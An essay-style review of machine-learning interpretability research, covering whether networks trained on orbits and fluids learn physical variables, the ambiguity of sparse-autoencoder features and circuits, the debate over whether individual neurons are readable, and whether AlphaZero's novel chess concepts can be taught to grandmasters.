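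A transformer given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. Averaging over many points also reduces the effect of noise, and these transformers predicted distant positions more accurately. The ellipse stays the same throughout the orbit and can be worked out from any long enough stretch of it, much like one of Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues' planets all orbited the same central mass, so the training data included no differences in that mass. Liu and colleagues also used probes but no interventions, and didn't check whether their "Newtonian" transformer could learn a new task from a few examples of the force. It might have failed Vafa and colleagues' test too.

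Liu and colleagues describe the transformer that fits ellipses as a curve-fitter and the one that computes forces as a physicist. The difference matters less for interpreting a network, because both sets of variables are in the textbooks. A researcher who probed only for forces would have thought the first transformer's representations were poor, when it was using Kepler's description rather than Newton's.

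### Two studies of one fluid model

Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that the research group Polymathic AI trained on simulations of fluids, plasmas, exploding stars and other systems. It predicts the next state of a system from the previous few. Two teams have examined its internals and formed very different impressions.

Fear and colleagues used simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past one another. The flow may stay smooth or roll up into vortices. They averaged Walrus's activations separately over runs with vortices and over smooth runs. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations, or subtracted one, while Walrus predicted a new flow.

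Removing this direction made vortices disappear, and adding it to a smooth flow produced them. The removal alone would be weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes from one step to the next, and an edit that suppressed all change would also leave a smooth flow smooth. The researchers found another direction that controlled how blurred the boundary between fluids was, as diffusion does, and a third that made the flow develop earlier or later.

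The directions also worked in other systems. The vortex direction increased rotation in a simulation of colliding gases, mostly along shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, where there is no flowing fluid to rotate, the same direction turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation.

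That is plausible, but the spirals could also appear because the direction means something like "draw a swirl here". Fear and colleagues made the edits in the last of Walrus's 40 blocks, just before it converts activations into a prediction. They also ask whether Walrus is simulating a real disturbance or only changing how the output looks. When they forced vortices into a flow that was far from forming them, the pressure and velocity became badly distorted.

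Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, started from the network's side. They trained a sparse autoencoder on block 20, in the middle of Walrus, and obtained 22,528 features. To find the ones worth examining, they compared each feature with the flow's enstrophy, which measures how much a fluid is spinning in total. At each point the vorticity, ω, is twice the rate at which the fluid there is rotating. (Physicists use the same letter for frequency.) Enstrophy is the sum of its square over the whole area:

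enstrophy = ∫ ω² dx.

A patch of area 2 that rotates at 3 radians per second has a vorticity of 6 and contributes 2 × 36 = 72. It would contribute the same amount if it rotated in the opposite direction.

The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To see what correlations chance could produce, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and set a threshold of 0.30, which only 1 per cent of the shuffled results exceeded. About 10 per cent of the features, or more than 2,000, passed it (the share is 6 per cent in one of the paper's charts). If so many features correlate with enstrophy, the correlation does little to show which of them represent it.

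The threshold was probably too easy to pass. Enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation, and so do many other quantities, such as how well the fluids have mixed. Any two quantities that drift steadily will be correlated, but shuffling the time steps removes the drift and the correlation it causes. Many of the 2,000 features may therefore be unrelated to rotation.

Maps of the features' activity were no clearer. One feature picked out the same bands of fluid early in two different simulations, but the resemblance disappeared at later steps. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that the features don't correspond cleanly to standard physical quantities. They add that this may be because of the sparse autoencoder, or because they looked at only one layer.

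Both teams can be right. Suppose Walrus uses a hundred features for vortices, each for a particular size, place or stage of growth. No single feature would closely track total enstrophy throughout a simulation, but all of them would be more active on average in runs with vortices. Subtracting the average activations in runs without vortices from those in runs with them would therefore give a direction that combines all hundred features, and adding that direction would produce vortices. The teams also studied different layers, and a concept could be spread across many features in the middle of the network but concentrated in fewer near the output.

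The two groups also asked different questions. Fear and colleagues chose a human concept and found a way to control it, which doesn't require Walrus to have a single variable for it. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald started with parts of the network and looked for a human concept to match each one, but didn't change any features to see what happened. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting that structure to known physics, and note that people often do the first without the second. An obvious next experiment would be to break the vortex direction into sparse-autoencoder features at the same layer and edit those one at a time.

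### Does human physics have to be built in?

Sceptics argue that machines rediscover physical laws only when people have built the physics in, and they have plenty of historical support. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported a program that found laws of motion in measurements of swinging pendulums without prior knowledge of physics. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer later showed that its method of scoring formulas implicitly relied on Newton's second law and related equations. Chen and colleagues, who include Lipson, also acknowledge that the program was given the right variables, such as angles and angular velocities.

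Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of real solar system data. Their network had to learn the planets' masses and the form of the force, but as Vafa and colleagues point out, its design already imposed Newton's laws of motion. The newer experiments also relied on the researchers' choices. SciNet's angles had to advance steadily, Chen and colleagues rounded to even numbers, and Liu and colleagues gave their transformer two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs two.

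But "human physics" covers different kinds of help. Building in the rule that forces are equal and opposite supplies part of the answer. Favouring smooth changes, a small number of variables or short formulas doesn't, because these preferences are just as useful in chemistry or economics. Physicists rely on them too, so a network that needs them is hardly at a disadvantage.

The best counterexample among the orbit experiments is the transformer with 100 visible positions, which Liu and colleagues treat as a partial failure. It was trained to predict orbits from noisy data in ordinary coordinates, with no hint about ellipses, and it still came to represent the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly. SciNet's pendulum experiment is another good case, since using only a few latent neurons and encouraging them to be independent was enough to separate frequency from damping.

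AI-Newton, a system that Fang and colleagues described in 2025, goes further in that it started without the concepts of mass, energy or force. From 46 simulated experiments, it arrived at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. However, it builds its concepts and laws out of symbols, using rules its designers chose. It shows that a machine can reinvent physical concepts if it has to write them as formulas, which an ordinary neural network doesn't have to do.

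In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on simulations of dark matter, with a penalty that kept the messages between its parts simple, and used symbolic regression to turn what it had learned into formulas. One formula estimated how densely dark matter gathers in a region from the masses nearby. It was new, so the researchers could not have built it into the network, and it worked better on unfamiliar data than the network did. The network's design did assume that objects affect one another in pairs, but that is a much weaker assumption than the formula itself.

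The sceptics are therefore right that prediction alone doesn't guarantee that a network will find the physicist's variables, but wrong if they mean that people must supply the law. In most of the clear successes, the information the network could use was limited by a small number of latent neurons, by having only two positions visible, or by a penalty on complicated messages. Walrus has 2,816 numbers at each point in the layer that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied, and no comparable pressure to describe a flow with only a few of them.

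## Are the parts that interpretability tools find the network's own, or the interpreter's?

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald couldn't tell whether Walrus or their sparse autoencoder was responsible for features that matched no physical quantity. Features that are easy to name raise a similar doubt, because people designed these tools to divide a network into parts that people can read, and the tools might produce such parts from almost any network.

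A part counts as the network's own here if the network computes with it as a unit. Suppose a tool finds one feature for blue things and another for squares in a vision network. Both are the network's own if later layers respond to each separately. If later layers respond only to blue squares, the interpreter has chosen to split a single blue-square feature in two, even though both halves have sensible names.

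### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each item in the dictionary. Most of the strengths are zero. Each item also has a fixed direction, d₁, d₂ and so on, and a decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

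x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation x̂ is from the real one. The second is a penalty that grows as more items become active, and researchers choose its weight, λ.

The penalty builds in the assumption that features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once. This is reasonable for text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "serendipitous", a concept that seldom comes up, but adds that a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare.

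The decoder's sum builds in two more assumptions. One is that each feature is linear, with a single direction whatever its strength. The other is that features are additive. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces the formal version to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 described networks in which

Ψ(A and B) = Ψ(A) + Ψ(B),

where Ψ(A) is the activation that represents A.

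Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to the assumptions that a direction has the same meaning at every strength and that adding two directions combines their meanings. He trained a single direction that, when added to a language model's activations, made the model perform any of four different tasks, depending only on how much of it he added. He also trained two directions that each produced one task but whose sum produced an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these directions deliberately, and they may never occur when the model reads ordinary text. He replies to this objection that nobody has defined what makes a direction natural. The experiments do show that a direction can steer a model towards a concept without having that meaning at every strength.

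Even if all three assumptions hold, the data may not be enough to identify the network's features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, rebuilding the activations gives no reason to separate them, because a single item for the pair works just as well.

A sparse autoencoder will return a sparse, linear and additive dictionary whether or not the network fits that description, but a poor reconstruction is some evidence that the network doesn't. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the real activations at one layer with reconstructions from the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The language model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, so the dictionaries had left out a good deal that the model was using.

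### Readable features from random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a network needs to have learned anything for interpretability tools to find parts in it. They took several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, which made the models useless for predicting text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the randomized and the original models.

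To score a feature, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. The scorer then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model tested, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

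One explanation is that text is already sparse and a random network largely preserves that sparsity. The word "lion" produces a similar activation every time, so a dictionary can have an item for it, and a description such as "the word 'lion'" will be accurate.

In the later layers of the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas features of the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. The sparse autoencoders had therefore picked up something that came from training, but the usual score couldn't detect it. This is more a reason to doubt high scores as evidence than to doubt the features themselves.

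### Different runs and larger dictionaries

If a network has one true list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best match in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

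For Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of the dictionary items were shared between runs. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 items, 30 per cent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the items in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared items were interpretable. One training run of the sparse autoencoder produced an item for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The item's description predicted its activity well, but another run produced nothing like it.

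The amount of disagreement depends on the tool. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an older design, found that more than 90 per cent of items were shared, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older design is more stable. But a consistent bias can also produce stability, so this doesn't show that the older design is closer to the truth.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Anthropic's early work, one item for base64 (a way of writing computer files as text) split into three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Leask and colleagues explain why a larger dictionary may also merge features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six items are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination.

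The penalty favours a single item for "blue square" over separate items for "blue" and "square". Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0), "square" is (0, 1), and the activation for a blue square is (1, 1). Separate items would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. Researchers usually fix every direction's length at 1, so a combined item would have the direction (0.71, 0.71) and need a strength of only 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but the one with the combined item has fewer active items and a smaller total, so it scores better in training even if the network keeps colour and shape separate.

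Leask and colleagues found both splitting and merging in real models. They took eight sparse autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, and moved items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some items improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionaries had missed, while others made it worse by repeating what was already there. When the researchers trained a further sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, an item for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that simply making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce a final list of items, and that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

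These results are strong evidence that sparse autoencoders have no unique list of features to find. They don't show that the features are imaginary, because something can have more than one correct decomposition, as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. But whether GPT-2 handles Einstein as a single feature or as a combination of "German" and "scientist" is a fact about GPT-2, and the only way to find out is to change one of the candidate features and see how the activity in later layers changes.

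### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined a tiny network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that always gave the right answer on their own. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. This makes about 45,500 explanations of a single network, not counting any in which several neurons share one step.

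XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to prove an explanation wrong. A harder task would rule out more candidate explanations, though a larger network would also allow more of them. The rival accounts of card-shuffling networks show that the problem isn't limited to XOR, since the same interventions supported an explanation that couldn't have been right for one of the networks.

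For language models, the answer also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, with circuits made of individual neurons. The component circuits were much the same across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. The neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks, and removing one harmed its own task far more than removing another task's circuit did. But only a small fraction of the neurons in the circuit for one example recurred across the task's other examples. Researchers can therefore find circuits that are consistent across examples or circuits that are specific to a task, but neither kind gives a good general description of how the model does the task.

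### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to be related to the emotions, because the analysis tested a huge number of places without accounting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness and a deeper one. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because the random network's activations do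 contain information about the words in a review, but it doesn't show that the network works out sentiment.

The deeper weakness is that several explanations may fit equally well, as with XOR, and a larger sample won't separate them. The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical model of the network. They should say which questions it has to answer (for example, what happens to the output if a certain neuron is switched off), which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

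L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, the answer predicted by e),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If several explanations have the lowest error, researchers should report all of them, or ask more searching questions until fewer remain. Dropping questions can never help, because it only makes more explanations fit.

The paper also recommends that researchers repeat the analysis on networks that lack the mechanism, such as ones with random weights, and report how much the result varies between runs. Twenty random networks can be enough, because the chance of the real network outscoring all of them by luck is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. Finally, the paper recommends that researchers state whether they claim to have shown what the network contains or how it computes.

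Comparison with random networks is worth adopting, and it would have caught the problem that Heap and colleagues found. It would not settle whether Einstein is one item or several, because dictionaries of both kinds could beat every random network. In principle, researchers should report all the explanations that fit, but nobody can list them for a large language model. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always settle the question either. The paper describes a case in which the two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other, and so equally simple.

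### The case for reading neurons directly

All of this assumes that researchers need a second model to make the first one readable. They came to believe this because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022 in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, remarked that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to clean features. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, began by arguing that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in the small model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI researchers used language models to explain neurons and judged only about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable, even on their most generous measure.

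Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has changed his mind. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that neurons can be interpreted as they are and that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced the best-known example, a car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread over dog neurons. Researchers assumed that the network stored the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

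He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99 to 100 per cent were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should instead have had to combine more unrelated things in each neuron.

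This is the best evidence in the essay because the two explanations predict different results. The jump to 99 per cent also shows that illegible neurons can be a side effect of a design that trains badly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron's responding to unrelated things does not prove superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons can lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons.

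Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron that uses max(0, ·) is either off or positive, but a neuron in Qwen's models multiplies two values, a gate that is mostly either near zero or positive and a second value that can have either sign. The product can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron may respond to different things in the two cases. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts poles instead of neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

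He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to related things, and may then extend to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", later also responded to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Each addition was closely related to the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined a fragment of spelling with an unrelated phrase.

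### Are the neurons really sparse, and is that enough?

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, judging by which other parts of the network drove them and used their output. Their conclusions are more cautious than the essay's, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

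Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model: it divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the loss within the same 2.9 per cent fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' selectivity also came from how tokens had already been sorted into experts. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked whether that is true of the model Tigges and colleagues used.

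A neuron's label takes a few seconds to read, so nobody can read 286,000 of them for every word. But researchers will usually want to explain one behaviour at a time, which may involve far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing, in November 2025, that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to the model. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* found that such circuits change from one example to the next, so we could know what every neuron in them does and still have no general account of how the model carries out the task.

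Even if a network's parts are clear, the connections between them may be hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the view that neurons are polysemantic, but its main point would hold even if Cammarata were right. Layers communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions for every part to have a direction perpendicular to all the others. If one part writes along (1, 0) and an unrelated part reads along (0.1, 0.99), the second will pick up a tenth of what the first writes. In the weights, this looks like a connection with a purpose, though it may be useless or even harmful to the model.

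In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greatest, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also notes that a method for breaking an MLP's weights into working parts found fewer parts than there are neurons. If she is right, Cammarata's conclusion holds for neurons, but researchers who study the residual stream will still need probes, dictionaries or some other way of choosing directions.

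### What does "one main job" measure?

The 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent figures measure different things. Researchers in 2023 used weaker tools on an older model and scored a description by how well it predicted a neuron's activations. The audits of Qwen3-32B measure whether a pole has one main job, and Cammarata says the answer depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He advises against taking any single score too seriously. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

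Looking mainly at strong activations is reasonable if the network relies on those, as the experiment with the weakest 92.2 per cent suggests. But a label can fit them well and still be wrong about the concept. Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given a neuron's description can distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose a neuron responds to several western American states, but someone labels it "Colorado". If it fires on 45 passages about Colorado and 5 about Utah, and we mix these with 50 random passages that mention neither state, the label correctly classifies 95 of the 100. To find the error, we would need to deliberately test passages about Utah and Arizona.

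Their other tests are harder to pass. They switched a neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones that a language model had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture much of a neuron's function in the network, which is more than Heap and colleagues' scoring method could show.

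A neuron's label may leave out the neuron's output. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs make it look like a classic polysemantic neuron, but its output has a single function, which is to make the word "John" more likely. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

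Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. That supports Cammarata, but the John neuron isn't much like a human concept. People don't think of a computer program and an evangelist as the same kind of thing, but the two share a name, which matters to a network that has to produce the next word. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons using both their inputs and their outputs, and could steer models with them about as well as with trained methods. So a label that covers both a neuron's inputs and its outputs predicts what happens when someone changes the neuron.

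Recursive generalization stretches the word "job" even further. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" is easy to follow once someone has watched it form, but no ordinary concept covers both ends. In the terms used earlier, the neuron is translatable but not familiar. We also risk finding such a path wherever we look, because a clever enough reader can connect almost any two things. To check for this, we could randomly mix the passages that activate unrelated neurons and see how often the auditors still report one main job with offshoots. Cammarata's better evidence comes from following neurons during training, since a real branch should appear after the one it grew from.

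There is little reason, then, to suspect that the tool created the neurons, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately and no second model has to choose the axes. Their labels still come from people, or from language models trained on human writing, and depend on which texts someone tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense, on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to bypass its safety training. Adversarial examples that fool vision networks are a good reason to run these tests, since a neuron's label could fail in the same way on a malicious prompt, where a safety researcher would most need to rely on it.

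## Can people learn concepts that a network has and they lack?

Every label for a neuron uses a concept that somebody already has, so labels may fail to capture concepts that only the network has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with the concepts people understand. If a concept is in both sets, an interpreter only has to find the match. Some of the other machine concepts are translatable, meaning that a good explanation could convey them to people, and the rest are alien.

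People may be able to learn a concept that nobody has yet, just as a six-year-old with no concept of acceleration can learn it later. Whether interpretability has a permanent limit therefore depends on what people could learn, which is much harder to find out than what they know now.

### Could a concept be impossible to explain?

According to the strong version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, provided that its knowledge lies within "some explanatory complexity class". According to the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either version and leave it to others to define the class. The missing definition is a serious gap because, if the class contains only what people can explain, the strong version is true by definition, and the question becomes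 whether neural networks' knowledge lies within it.

The principle resembles the physicist David Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers. His argument is modeled on Alan Turing's theory of computation. Given enough memory and time, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, because it can simulate the supercomputer step by step. If explanation works the same way, people with enough time and paper can understand anything that any other mind can.

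A person could simulate a network by hand without understanding it. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights and needs roughly one multiplication per weight to choose the next fragment of text. Someone who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would finish in about four years and still not know why the model chose that fragment.

An explanation therefore has to be much shorter than the calculation, and a short one may not exist. Suppose a network's concept depends on 20 yes-or-no properties of the input, with no pattern to which combinations count. The only full explanation is a table with 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. Each row is easy to understand, and at ten seconds a row we could read the table in four months, but nobody could remember it. With 50 properties, reading the table would take more than 300 million years. The second concept is alien in practice,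 although it differs from the first only in the length of its table.

An optimist can reply that a network can't be using a table like this if it gives right answers for inputs it has never received. It must have found a pattern, and a pattern allows a shorter description. This is a good reply to the example, but the shortest description of a real pattern could still contain a billion numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that compression doesn't guarantee understanding, since a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

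The strong principle allows people as much time as they need, along with concise explanations and tools such as memory devices. But anyone who has to decide next month whether a model is safe has limited time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" in the weak principle could mean most of the variation in a network's behaviour. By that measure, an alien concept that affected one answer in a thousand would hardly count, even if that answer mattered more than all the others.

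### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network takes in a position, suggests promising moves and predicts the game's result. A search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in the AlphaZero network. They took some definitions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained linear probes to read each concept from every layer at many points in AlphaZero's training. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network. Accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training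 steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically levelled off by about the tenth of 20 layers.

AlphaZero learned to encode many human chess concepts without any human examples, which suggests that the game itself makes them useful. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation, so AlphaZero may not use all of these concepts to choose its moves.

Late in training, the probes that predicted Stockfish's scores for threats and material (the value of each side's pieces) became less accurate, even though AlphaZero was still getting stronger. One possible reason is that the network's version of a concept had become better than Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could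 capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula still counted the queen in Black's favour, while the network's activations seemed to reflect the coming capture.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues are more pessimistic about a different network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They conclude that its later layers "think like aliens". They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

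These concepts may fade simply because the later layers no longer need them. A network could use control of the centre to compare moves, then discard that information once it has chosen one. The probes show that six human concepts fade, but they don't show what replaces them. Simple probes may also miss a concept encoded in an unexpected way, as happened with Othello-GPT. Lomasov and colleagues tried a more flexible probe, which read all of a layer's activations together. It did worse than the simple probes despite having access to everything they used, probably because it had too few examples to learn from.

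Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. The probes did worse than on ordinary chess, and the researchers infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. They put the drop at 10 to 20 per cent, but their results for individual concepts show drops of between 1 and 12 percentage points. The best type of probe was still right more than 70 per cent of the time on every concept. The decline is modest, and part of it may come from the probes, which were trained only on ordinary positions.

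### Finding a concept without a human label

Both of these studies began with a list of human concepts, so neither could have discovered one that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with AlphaZero's choices instead. During its search, AlphaZero prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction v in the activations such that

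v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of a rejected one. Whatever v represents, the preferred line always has at least as much of it. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose one in which as few neurons as possible play a part.

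To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters to the candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. To test this, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. In the examples they report, it improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

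The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues compared how well they could reconstruct each concept's direction from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and those for human games covered 7,857, which left some room for new concepts. However, the filter only compares games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid playing it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

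### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts from puzzles. Each player had a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

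| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

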